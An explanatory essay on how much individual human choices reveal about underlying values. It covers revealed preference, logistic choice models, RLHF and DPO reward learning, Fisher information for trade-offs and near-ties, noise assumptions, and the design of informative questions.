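# Which human choices reveal the most about underlying values

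## Background: inferring values from choices

Someone who gives up a third of their pay to live near a sick parent reveals a lot about their values, while someone who takes the better-paid of two otherwise identical jobs reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would do the same. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to infer what people care about from choices like these. AI companies now do this too, by asking people to choose between two machine-written answers and training language models on the results.

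A value is something a person cares about across many situations, such as honesty, safety or family. Its weight measures how much it counts against other considerations when the person makes a choice. Choosing between a better-paid job and one near a parent involves a trade-off, because each option is better on something the person values, while choosing between two jobs that differ only in pay does not. Concentration is the degree to which a small share of choices carries most of the information about a person's values. If concentration is high, an observer could learn more from a few trade-offs and rare high-stakes decisions than from years of routine behavior, and anyone training an AI system on human choices would want to know whether the data contain enough of them.

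In *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) measured how much income people would give up to live near family. Respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey compared their current home with two imaginary destinations that differed in features such as income, crime, house size and distance from family, and stated the chance that they would choose each. The median respondent would forgo over 43 percent of income to live close to family (another draft puts the average nearer 30 percent). People who described themselves as "rooted" would give up about 56 percent, and those who called themselves "mobile" about 29 percent. People would therefore disagree about a one-third pay cut, which on these estimates a typical rooted person would accept and a typical mobile person would refuse. These answers are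 hypothetical, but people's actual moves suggest a similar preference. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The ties that bind*, the sociologist Olav Sorenson and a Danish colleague studied where Danish workers moved in 2002 and found that personal ties outweighed higher salaries.

### Revealed preference and the logistic model

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 to study consumers without measuring their satisfaction. If a shopper could afford both A and B and bought A, the shopper has revealed a preference for A. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no contradictory cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), then some utility function fits all of it. This means that each option can be given a score so that the shopper always chose the highest-scoring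 option available.

Stated preferences, by contrast, are what people say they would choose. The choices of annotators, who answer questions in AI training, fall somewhere in between, since they are real choices but annotators rarely have to live with the results. It is also not settled whether people have fixed preferences to observe. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* notes that preferences shift with context, framing and the number of options, so people may construct them at the moment of choice. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, an essay on the idea of "true preference" in behavioral economics, describes such shifts as systematic patterns that break the consistency economists used to assume.

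A ranking of options is still some way from a set of weights. To get weights, researchers usually write utility as a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x measures how much of one consideration an option offers, and each w is the weight on it. They then allow for noise, the part of a choice that does not come from the person's values, such as slips, mood or guessing. The standard way to do so is the logistic model, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In it the chance of choosing A over B depends only on A's advantage in utility:

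P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Suppose the distant job pays $60,000 and the job near the parent pays $40,000. Each $10,000 adds one point of utility, and living near the parent adds three. The nearby job is then one point ahead, and the person takes it with probability 73 percent. If living near the parent adds five points, the probability is 95 percent, and if it adds zero, the probability is 12 percent. An observer who first considers five and zero equally likely, and then sees the person take the nearby job, should assign 89 percent probability to five.

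If both jobs are equally far from the parent, the person takes the better-paid one with probability 88 percent, however much the distance matters to them. The distance term is the same for both jobs and cancels, so the observer learns nothing about its weight. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the general rule that comparisons can identify only those weights that change the difference in utility between the options.

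The same logic applies to traces of past behavior. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot that infers what its owner, Alice, wants from the state of her room. If Alice often walks past a vase and it is still whole, she has probably been taking care of it. If the vase is somewhere she never goes near, it would be whole whether she cared or not, so the robot learns little.

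Two limits follow from the formula. First, doubling every weight has the same effect as reducing the noise, so choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences from few slips. Ratios of weights are more reliable, which is one reason to express results as a share of income. Second, answers that never vary give only a bound. About 12 percent of respondents in Koşar and colleagues' study put the chance of staying home at 100 percent in every scenario. Koşar and colleagues could conclude that these people's cost of moving exceeded anything on offer, but not by how much, and left them out of the main estimates.

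### From comparisons to a trained language model

A comparison consists of a question about which of two options a person prefers and the person's answer. A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons, and a typical entry holds a prompt, two AI responses and a label for the preferred one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second response. It is hard to tell whether the user wanted the right name, the fuller answer or the caution, because the chosen response offers all three. In this respect, the choice is more like taking a better-paid job, which people can do for many reasons, than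 like moving to be near a parent.

The method for turning such entries into a finished model became widely known through InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of many prompts. A ranking of four yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how much people will like the response.

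The reward model is the logistic model with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Training adjusts the network so that the difference between two responses' scores is as close as possible to the log odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score can produce responses that the reward model overrates and people dislike. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

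Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective: a high score, minus the penalty for drifting. The best possible model for that objective has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Turned around, this means that a trained model already contains an implied reward for each response:

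reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the logistic formula applies directly to the language model's probabilities. If β is 1 and the model has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implied probability that a person prefers the first is 80 percent. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied preferences fit the recorded labels. It is simpler to run than RLHF but depends on the same account of how people choose.

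Annotators' labels also do not always reflect how they themselves weigh competing values. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in InstructGPT's training data but asked annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, a label could reflect the company's ordering more than the annotator's. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly.

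### Three aims that call for different data

People collect comparisons for different purposes. A personal assistant would need to learn one person's weights. A social scientist, or a company that serves many countries, may want to learn how people differ. Most preference datasets in AI have the more modest goal of training a model whose responses people like.

A choice is informative if seeing it reduces uncertainty about some quantity, usually the weights, so the term has no definite meaning until that quantity is stated. Choices on the question about the South African president reveal almost nothing about one user's weights, and because nearly everyone prefers the right name, they also reveal almost nothing about how users differ. Training on those choices can still improve a language model that gets presidents wrong.

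The question about a pay cut of a third is useful for learning how people differ, because it separates rooted people from mobile ones. An observer who already knows that someone is deeply rooted, and wants to find out how deeply, would learn little from it and should propose a larger cut, near the point where that person might refuse.

Pooling choices from different people can also hide how their values differ. Suppose half of all annotators firmly prefer response A and the other half B. A single reward model fitted to all of them will give the two responses equal scores, as it would if everyone were indifferent. This may be tolerable for a model that has to please the average user, but it removes the information needed to study differences between people. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the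 disagreement was noise and how much came from real differences in values.

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must decide what to estimate before they choose a method. The target could be an average, the preferences of a subgroup or of one person, or a compromise that holds up across groups. PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to study variation between users. These targets overlap, since people share many values. *Data for IRL*, a research summary about learning values from behavior, points out that a learner can start from what it has learned about other people, so it need not relearn for each person that they dislike hurting others without reason.

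### Why the inference needs assumptions

Real choices come not only from values and random noise, as assumed so far, but also from false beliefs, habits, social norms and systematic mistakes. *Data for IRL* warns that if a walker takes a longer route because they have never heard of the shortcut, an observer who assumes they knew about it will conclude that the walker likes something along the longer route. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

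Evans and his coauthors tried to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one of their simulated cases, a diner walks through a small town three times and ends up at a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. In an ordinary analysis, the diner prefers donuts and the cafe visit is noise. Their model included temptation, a pull that grows sharply as a reward gets close, and gave a 0.59 probability that the diner prefers the cafe. That is not much better than even, and it depends on how much random noise is assumed at the outset. People reason in a similar way. In a study of 120 people who had already seen a diner favor the cafe, participants read that the diner had either stopped at the donut store or taken a detour around it. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for the stop, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation for the detour.

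Observing more behavior does not remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the joint product of what a person wants and a "planner" that turns wants into actions, biases included. They prove that for any behavior and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. The person might want exactly what they do and be perfectly rational, want the opposite and fail every time, or want nothing and act by rote. All of these explanations fit the evidence, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Favoring the simplest explanation does not help, because these absurd ones are among the simplest. The observer therefore needs assumptions about how people err, which behavior alone cannot supply. This does not make inference hopeless, since people often agree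 about when someone else is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share such assumptions.

The logistic model is one assumption of this kind. It treats errors as random and rarer as the gap in utility grows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption helps an observer watching someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. If the observer can assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can work out the best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the rest. If the viewer's choices instead settle into the logistic pattern with a known amount of noise, the observer can recover the strength of the preferences by counting how often the viewer picks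 each genre, because the frequency of second-best choices indicates how large the gap in utility is.

Economists have some guidance on when to doubt that a real decision reveals a person's values. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that fit a person's actions from those that represent their actual interests. It cites four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 percent belonged to the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86 to 96 percent did. It is hard to believe that the employees' values had changed that much.

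Beshears and colleagues name five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's actual preferences: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. Most of these apply to saving for retirement, buying a house and choosing a medical treatment. The last two are rare, high-stakes decisions, the kind one might expect to reveal the most about values. An observer who uses such a decision to infer how much someone values different things has to weigh what it would reveal if the person were well informed against the greater chance that they made a mistake.

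## Mathematical theory: how stakes and closeness make a choice informative

The logistic model makes it possible to calculate how much a choice reveals, provided that the person is well informed and errs only at random. Suppose someone has two job offers. The first job is a hours closer to a sick parent, and the second pays more. As before, $10,000 of pay adds one point of utility, and b is the value of the extra pay in those points. An observer knows a and b but not w, the number of points that each hour is worth to this person. The first job's advantage in utility is

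w·a − b

and the logistic formula turns this into p, the chance that the person takes the first job.

### The information in one choice

Statisticians use Fisher information, which takes its name from Ronald Fisher, to measure how sharply an observation pins down an unknown number. For this choice it equals

I = a² · p(1 − p)

The formula comes from how the log probability of each answer changes with w. As w increases, the log probability of taking the first job rises at a rate of a(1 − p), and the log probability of taking the second falls at a rate of a·p. Averaging the squares of these rates, weighted by each answer's probability, gives the information from the choice, a²·p(1 − p). Information from separate choices adds up, and with many choices, the standard error of the best estimate of w is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

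The factor p(1 − p) is largest for close calls. It is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to take either job, 0.09 when they take one 90 percent of the time, and 0.01 at 99 percent. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online store whose users skip nearly every product it recommends. A user who mildly dislikes a product and one who hates it will both skip it, so the store can't use their choices to tell them apart, though the time they take to decide may help.

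The factor a² represents the stakes. If a is 3, raising w from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.3 points to the first job's advantage, enough to turn an even choice into a 57–43 one. If a is 0.5, the same change adds only 0.05 points, and an even choice becomes about 51–49. Because a is squared, six times as many hours give 36 times as much information, as long as the choice remains equally close. The pay difference b affects the information only through p. A large b is useful because it balances a large a, which would otherwise make the choice lopsided.

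Suppose that w is 2, so an hour is worth $20,000 of pay to this person, and compare three choices:

- A small close call: the first job is half an hour closer and the second pays $10,000 more (a = 0.5, b = 1). The information is 0.0625.
- A dilemma: the first job is three hours closer and the second pays $60,000 more (a = 3, b = 6). The information is 2.25.
- An easy choice: the first job is three hours closer and the pay is the same (a = 3, b = 0). The information is about 0.022.

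To estimate w with a standard error of 0.2, or $2,000 an hour, an observer would need about 11 dilemmas, 400 small close calls or 1,100 easy choices. (The figure for dilemmas is rough, since the formula for the standard error is reliable only in larger samples.)

A hypothetical record of 100 choices contains 90 easy ones, nine small close calls and one dilemma. On these assumptions, the total information the observer gains is about 4.8, and the dilemma supplies 47 percent of it.

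The 90 easy choices together supply another 42 percent, even though nearly everyone would make them the same way. All of it comes from slips, in which the person turns down the closer job. The model predicts that this person will slip about once in 400 easy choices, and would do so more often if w were lower. An observer who knows exactly how noisy the person is can therefore learn something about w from how rarely they slip. But if the observer has to estimate the noise from the same 100 choices, the easy ones add nothing to what the observer knows about w, because few slips could mean either low noise or a strong preference. The dilemma's share then rises to 80 percent.

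### Noise that grows with the stakes

So far we have assumed that the noise is the same size in every choice, so a person weighing three hours against $60,000 makes errors no larger, in points of utility, than when weighing half an hour against $10,000. This may overstate how informative high-stakes choices are, since people often judge large amounts less precisely than small ones.

If noise instead grows in proportion to the stakes, we can model this simply by dividing each utility difference by the larger of the two stakes, measured in utility and treated as fixed. This divisor is 1 for the small close call and 6 for both the dilemma and the easy choice. The dilemma then becomes mathematically identical to the small close call, and its information drops from 2.25 to 0.0625. The information in each easy choice more than doubles, to 0.049, because the outcome is less predictable. The dilemma's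 share of the total falls from 47 percent to about 1 percent.

That second result depends on an odd prediction, however. Under this rule the person would turn down a job that is three hours closer, at the same pay, 27 percent of the time. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a model that avoids this. They argue that comparisons are hard when people have to make large trade-offs, and easy when one option is at least as good in every respect. In their model the chance of choosing A over B depends on the ratio

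(U(A) − U(B)) / d(A, B)

where d(A, B) adds up the sizes of all the differences between the options, in utility, regardless of which option each one favors. For the two jobs the ratio is (w·a − b) / (w·a + b). Doubling both stakes leaves it unchanged, so a dilemma is again no more informative than a small close call. But when b is zero the ratio is 1 for any positive w. The easy choices then carry no information about w at all, and the ten close calls, including the dilemma, carry 10 percent each.

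The results also depend on the amount of noise, even if the noise doesn't grow with the stakes. The table shows how the information in the same 100 choices would divide under different assumptions.

| Noise | 90 easy choices | 9 small close calls | 1 dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 42% | 12% | 47% |
| Constant, half as large | under 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Constant, twice as large | 93% | 1% | 6% |
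| Constant, but the observer must estimate it | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Proportional to the larger stake | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Shubatt and Yang's ratio | 0% | 90% | 10% |

One dilemma can dominate the record only if noise stays roughly constant as the stakes rise and is either small or unknown to the observer. Closeness concentrates information somewhat more reliably than stakes do. Under Shubatt and Yang's ratio, a tenth of the choices still carry all the information, but the high-stakes one among them has no special role.

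Much of the evidence on which of these assumptions describes people comes from economists who study choices between gambles. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, identifies a defect in models with constant noise. If Anne is more risk-averse than Bob, we would expect her to choose the safer of two gambles more often than he does, but these models don't guarantee it. A risk-averse person's utility rises less and less steeply with money, so the utilities of large prizes can be so close together that Anne's choices in the model are almost random. Wilcox's solution, called contextual utility, divides each utility difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes that either gamble could produce, which is close to dividing by the stakes. In a well-known experimental dataset from Hey and Orme, contextual utility explained people's choices better than models with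 constant noise did, and its advantage was larger in predicting new choices. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) compares several models person by person. When the analysis holds the noise scale fixed, contextual utility fits more people best than any other model does.

This does not establish that noise grows with the stakes, because an economist could respond to the same problem by revising the utility function instead of the noise. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that the problem with Anne and Bob persists even when researchers estimate each person's noise along with their attitude to risk and assume no particular shape for the noise. It recommends using a utility function from a family in which a more risk-averse person always chooses the safer option more often. Revising the utility function may have different implications from revising the noise for how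 much a high-stakes choice reveals.

Differences between people also make choices harder to interpret. Researchers rarely have many repeated choices from one person, so they often pool choices from a group. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how this can mislead them. In one experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time. If everyone shared the same tastes and noise depended only on the utility gap, they should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks more than 84 percent of the time, since that gap would be the widest. They did so only 61 percent of the time. The same figures could arise without noise if people had different fixed preferences, with 39 percent always preferring fruit snacks to KitKat and the rest always preferring KitKat. A researcher who inferred that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare could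 therefore be wrong. Si developed a statistical test that allows for such differences and applied it to this experiment and to another on judging images. In both, differences between people were enough to explain the pattern well.

The cleanest test would give one person a small and a large version of the same near-tie, many times over. For the person who values an hour at $20,000, the closer job could be made 10 percent more attractive than in the earlier examples, so that the choice is 33 minutes against $10,000 in the small version and three hours and 18 minutes against $60,000 in the large one. If noise is constant, they will take the closer job 52 percent of the time in the small version and 65 percent in the large one. If noise is proportional to the stakes, the figure will be about 52 percent in both. Nobody makes life-changing decisions often enough for this test, so the evidence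 has to come from smaller choices. Shubatt and Yang found that people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest, and that closeness could not fully explain the difference.

An observer who assumes constant noise when it is really proportional will treat the answer to the dilemma as 36 times as informative as it is. If that answer was a slip, the observer's estimate will be badly off. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this kind of error in simulations of a robot that learns what a person wants. Overestimating how precisely the person chooses did much more damage than underestimating it. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot's model assigns to that answer under the person's true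 preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed precision rises. When the simulated people were very noisy, the robot learned more from their comparisons than from demonstrations of what they wanted, and when they were precise, the reverse was true. Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring noise directly, by first asking people to pursue a goal that the robot already knows.

### Several weights at once

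A choice carries information only about the considerations on which its options differ, as with the two jobs equally far from the parent. To keep track of several weights at once, Fisher information becomes a matrix. Liu and colleagues give the contribution of one comparison as

p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

where x lists the differences between the two options, one for each consideration, and x xᵀ is the square table of their products. The diagonal entries show how much the comparison reveals about each weight if the others are known. The entries off the diagonal show how far the observer might confuse one weight with another.

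Suppose an observer wants to learn what someone would pay for an hour less travel and for a year of guaranteed employment. The observer can ask ten questions and adjusts the pay so that each one is a close call. Here are four ways to use them:

- All ten jobs are two hours closer, and job security never varies. The diagonal entries are 10 for distance and 0 for security.
- Five jobs are two hours closer, and the other five offer two more years of security. The entries are 5 and 5.
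- All ten jobs are two hours closer and offer two more years. The entries are 10 and 10, but so are the entries off the diagonal, and the observer learns only what the two advantages are worth together.
- Five jobs offer both advantages, and five are two hours closer but offer two years less. The entries are 10 and 10, and those off the diagonal cancel to zero.

The third plan has the same weakness as the question about the South African president, and asking more questions of that kind would not tell the reasons apart.

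D-optimal design, a standard way to rank such plans, selects the set of questions that maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix. For two weights, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, so the four plans score 0, 25, 0 and 100. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible values for all the weights together. If the questions reveal nothing about some weight or combination of weights, this region is infinitely long in one direction and the determinant is zero. Among other criteria, A-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the estimated weights, and G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any single prediction.

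The fourth plan scores best partly because every question in it varies both considerations. This advantage might disappear in practice, because people may find such questions harder. In an example from Shubatt and Yang, an option with scores of 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important features competes with one that scores 3, 15 and 5. The first is better by three points overall, but the differences on the individual features add up to 19 points, so the ratio of these two numbers, which their model uses, is only 0.16. If the first option scored 3, 14 and 9 instead, it would still be three points better, but the differences would add up to only five points and the ratio would rise to 0.6. Someone designing questions therefore has to weigh the extra information a complicated question would carry in theory against the extra noise in the answers.

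Simpler ways to select questions use only part of the formula. Shen and colleagues describe one that picks the comparisons closest to 50–50, so it would rate the small close call and the dilemma equally. Another picks the comparisons with the largest predicted gap, so it would favor the easy choice. A third picks comparisons with large and varied differences between options but ignores how close the choice is, so it can't distinguish the dilemma from the easy choice. D-optimal design accounts for the size of the differences, the closeness of the choice, and the variety of questions.

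However, the formula requires p, which depends on the weights we are trying to learn. The usual solution is to calculate p from the current best estimate of the weights and update that estimate as answers arrive, as many algorithms for choosing questions do.

Variety matters even more for reward models, which use far more than two features. In LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues, the internal representation of a response has 4,096 dimensions. Each comparison adds information in only one direction, so with fewer than 4,096 comparisons the determinant must be zero. Shen and colleagues avoid this by adding a term for the learner's prior assumptions, and they apply the method only to the network's last layer, where the reward is a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks. The information also depends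 on who answers. In Liu and colleagues' version of the logistic model, an annotator who is twice as precise supplies four times as much information on an exact tie.

### Locating a weight and detecting a winner

Close calls are the best choices for estimating a weight, but they are nearly useless for deciding which option is better overall. In the dilemma, a weight w of exactly 2 makes the two jobs equally good. If the person faces many similar dilemmas and takes the closer job about half the time, the observer can conclude that w is near 2, because the person would take the closer job only 35 percent of the time if w were 1.8, and 65 percent of the time if it were 2.2. But the observer can't learn which job is better, because the two are equally good.

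If one option is slightly better, the observer can find out, but slowly. Let ε be the preference margin, meaning how far the share of answers in favor of the better option lies from one half. The observer has to decide between two hypotheses: that the first option's share is ½ + ε, or that it is ½ − ε. Each answer multiplies the odds between them by (½ + ε)/(½ − ε) in one direction or the other, and answers in the right direction outnumber the rest by a fraction 2ε. On average, then, one answer shifts the log odds by

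2ε · ln[(½ + ε)/(½ − ε)] ≈ 8ε²

The evidence per answer grows with the square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Starting from even odds, it takes about five answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 when 75 percent of answers favor the better option, about 150 when 55 percent do, and about 3,700 when 51 percent do. The same arithmetic applies to the number of votes needed to tell two similar AI models apart.

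High stakes help with estimating w, but not with determining which job is better. The information about w depends on a, the full difference in hours, even if the extra pay cancels it out, whereas the evidence about which job is better depends only on the difference that remains after pay and hours offset each other.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are poorly suited to finding winners because they account for how uncertain the learner is about the utility difference in each pair, but not for whether the range of plausible values includes zero. A learner may be unsure how much better one response is and still be sure that it is better, in which case more answers on that pair would be wasted. Another pair's winner may remain unknown despite a much more precise estimate, because the range still includes zero.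 Zhao and Jun's method selects the pair whose range extends furthest past zero on the less likely side.

They illustrate the reduction in questions with a set of d pairs, each testing a different consideration. All but one have a utility difference of 1, and the last has a small difference, which they also call ε. If a method spreads its questions to reduce uncertainty evenly, the number of answers it needs grows like d/ε². With their method, the number grows like d + 1/ε², because it soon stops asking about the clear cases. For 100 pairs and a smallest difference of 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

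Zhao and Jun want to identify the winner in every pair, so they need many answers on near-ties. A company that only wants a model people like could leave some near-ties unresolved, since a response almost as good as the best one will please users almost as much. An observer who wants to know one person's weights should seek out near-ties and doesn't need to care which option wins.

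## Mathematical theory: choices near a person's threshold

In the logistic model, people sometimes choose the option they value less. If they never did, each choice would rule out every weight that would have led to the opposite choice. Someone who took a job three hours closer to a parent over one that paid $60,000 more would have to value an hour at $20,000 or more. Taking a job half an hour closer over one that paid $10,000 more would imply the same $20,000 minimum, so the high-stakes choice would be no more informative than the low-stakes one. Only the position of the limit would matter. An observer who already knew that this person valued an hour at $15,000 or more would learn nothing from seeing them give up $5,000 to save one.

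### The region that remains

When two weights are unknown, each possible pair is a point on a map. The horizontal axis shows how much the person values an hour less travel, and the vertical axis shows how much they value a year of guaranteed employment. Each choice divides the map with a straight line, and the person's answer rules out every point on one side.

Suppose the person makes five choices:

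- They take a job two hours closer for $20,000 less pay, so an hour is worth at least $10,000.
- They refuse a job one hour closer for $30,000 less, so an hour is worth at most $30,000.
- They take two more years of guaranteed employment for $10,000 less, so a year is worth at least $5,000.
- They refuse one more year for $20,000 less, so a year is worth at most $20,000.
- At equal pay, they take a job that is one hour closer but guaranteed for one year less, so an hour is worth at least as much as a year.

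The limits on the separate weights form a rectangle, and the choice between an hour and a year cuts off its upper left corner. The person's true weights lie in the five-sided region that remains.

Any choice whose line misses this region is redundant, because the observer could have predicted the answer. For example, the person might take a job that is two hours closer and guaranteed for two more years, for $20,000 less. This would show that an hour and a year are together worth at least $10,000, but the observer already knew they were worth at least $15,000. New choices can also make old ones redundant. If the person gives up $20,000 to save a single hour, the earlier $10,000 minimum for an hour no longer matters. The choice between an hour and a year also becomes redundant, since a year is worth at most $20,000.

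Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, calculated how many sides such a region has on average if the choices are random. With d considerations, the average approaches 2(d − 1) as the number of choices grows. Pay counts as a consideration, so d is 3 in the job example. About four of 1,000 random choices would form the boundary, and the observer could discard the rest without losing any information. With ten considerations, about 18 would form the boundary.

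This concentration is very high, but it is an average that counts every consistent pattern of answers equally, and real people's answers are not spread evenly across those patterns. The observer also can't tell in advance which choices will be on the boundary. Their lines pass closest to the person's true weights from each direction, so finding them requires some idea of those weights.

### Teaching with as few demonstrations as possible

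A teacher who already knows the weights can pick out the choices that best reveal them. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Brown and Niekum looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that would convey a reward function, which scores situations by how desirable they are. Inverse reinforcement learning infers such a function from behavior. Many reward functions lead to the same behavior, so Brown and Niekum only required the learner to find one that would make it act as the teacher does.

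A grid of six cells illustrates the problem. One cell is grey, the rest are white, and the exit is in the top left corner. One demonstration shows a route to the exit that avoids the grey cell. The learner can conclude that grey is no better than white, but the two might still be equally bad. If the demonstration instead starts in the top right corner, avoiding the grey cell means taking a longer route. That single demonstration conveys as much about the weights as watching the teacher start from every cell, because the teacher has to choose between a shorter route and one that avoids the grey cell.

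Brown and Niekum's algorithm first finds the teacher's best move in every cell, lists the limits that these moves place on the weights, and deletes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most remaining limits, until none are left. This greedy method may not find the smallest set, but Brown and Niekum prove that it comes within a fixed factor of the best possible result if the demonstrations contain no errors.

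On random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the algorithm needed to demonstrate about 17 moves on average, and learners then chose wrongly in fewer than 1 percent of cells. An earlier method, which tried to shrink the volume of the remaining region, stopped after five to eight moves, and its learners chose wrongly in 19 to 31 percent of cells. A minority of moves was therefore enough, though a much larger share than four in 1,000.

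The algorithm can't discover a person's values, because it needs the reward function as input. It is more useful as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. In Brown and Niekum's tests, a learner that asked about the cell where a mistake might lose the most reward came close to the teacher's performance, while one that asked about the cell where it was least sure of the right move did no better than asking at random.

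They also found that a learner does better if it knows the demonstrations come from a teacher, since it can then take into account what the teacher chose not to show. This reasoning rarely works for everyday choices, because people seldom choose a job or a home to reveal their values.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses the same geometry to test whether a robot shares a person's reward function. In a driving simulation, a program standing in for the person answered 100 comparisons. After redundant comparisons were removed, one test needed only six to classify every candidate reward function correctly. A pilot with real people's answers reached 72 percent accuracy, so the reduction to six may depend heavily on consistent answers.

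High stakes were a poor guide to which questions to keep. One method in *Value Alignment Verification* selects "critical states", in which the best action is much better than the average one. Many of these were redundant, since different situations are often important for similar reasons. If a driver brakes for pedestrians on ten occasions, all ten choices are high-stakes, but the last nine add little to what the first revealed.

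Random comparisons can miss the most important consideration. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, simulated a robot that had to cross a grid without touching lava. Random pairs of routes rarely differed in contact with lava, so many of the comparisons revealed nothing about the weight on avoiding it, which was the largest weight. Emergency stops taught the robot more because they clustered just before it would have entered the lava.

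Larian and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback. A demonstration rules out many weights at once, since the person preferred it to every available alternative, while a comparison sets only one limit. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights after five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did with unlimited feedback, because they can set any route against any other. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some weights undetermined if the available routes don't differ in ways that would reveal them. The robot performed perfectly on new grids when Larian and colleagues' algorithm selected both the environments and the questions, but it made serious mistakes after the same number of randomly chosen questions.

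### Picking questions by halving

An observer who doesn't know the weights can still avoid most redundant questions by using each answer to choose the next one. Suppose someone would accept a pay cut of up to 37 percent to live near a parent, and the observer knows only that the limit lies between 0 and 100 percent. The observer always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, so each answer halves it. The person refuses a 50 percent cut, accepts 25 percent, refuses 37.5 percent, and then accepts 31.3, 34.4, 35.9 and 36.7 percent. After these seven answers, the limit must lie between 36.7 and 37.5 percent.

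Random questions would take far longer. With 100 of them spread evenly over the range, the nearest question on either side of the limit would be about one percentage point away on average. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, for problems of this kind, log₂(m) + 1 chosen questions can provide as much information as m random ones, or just under eight for m = 100. If we sort the 100 random questions by size, the answers switch from "accept" to "refuse" exactly once. The learner only has to find the switch to infer the other answers.

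This depends on the person making no mistakes. If they accept the 50 percent cut by accident, all the remaining questions will be about cuts above 50 percent and will be wasted. The later questions are also the closest calls, so noise affects them most. In practice an observer would have to repeat some of them, which reduces the advantage over random questions.

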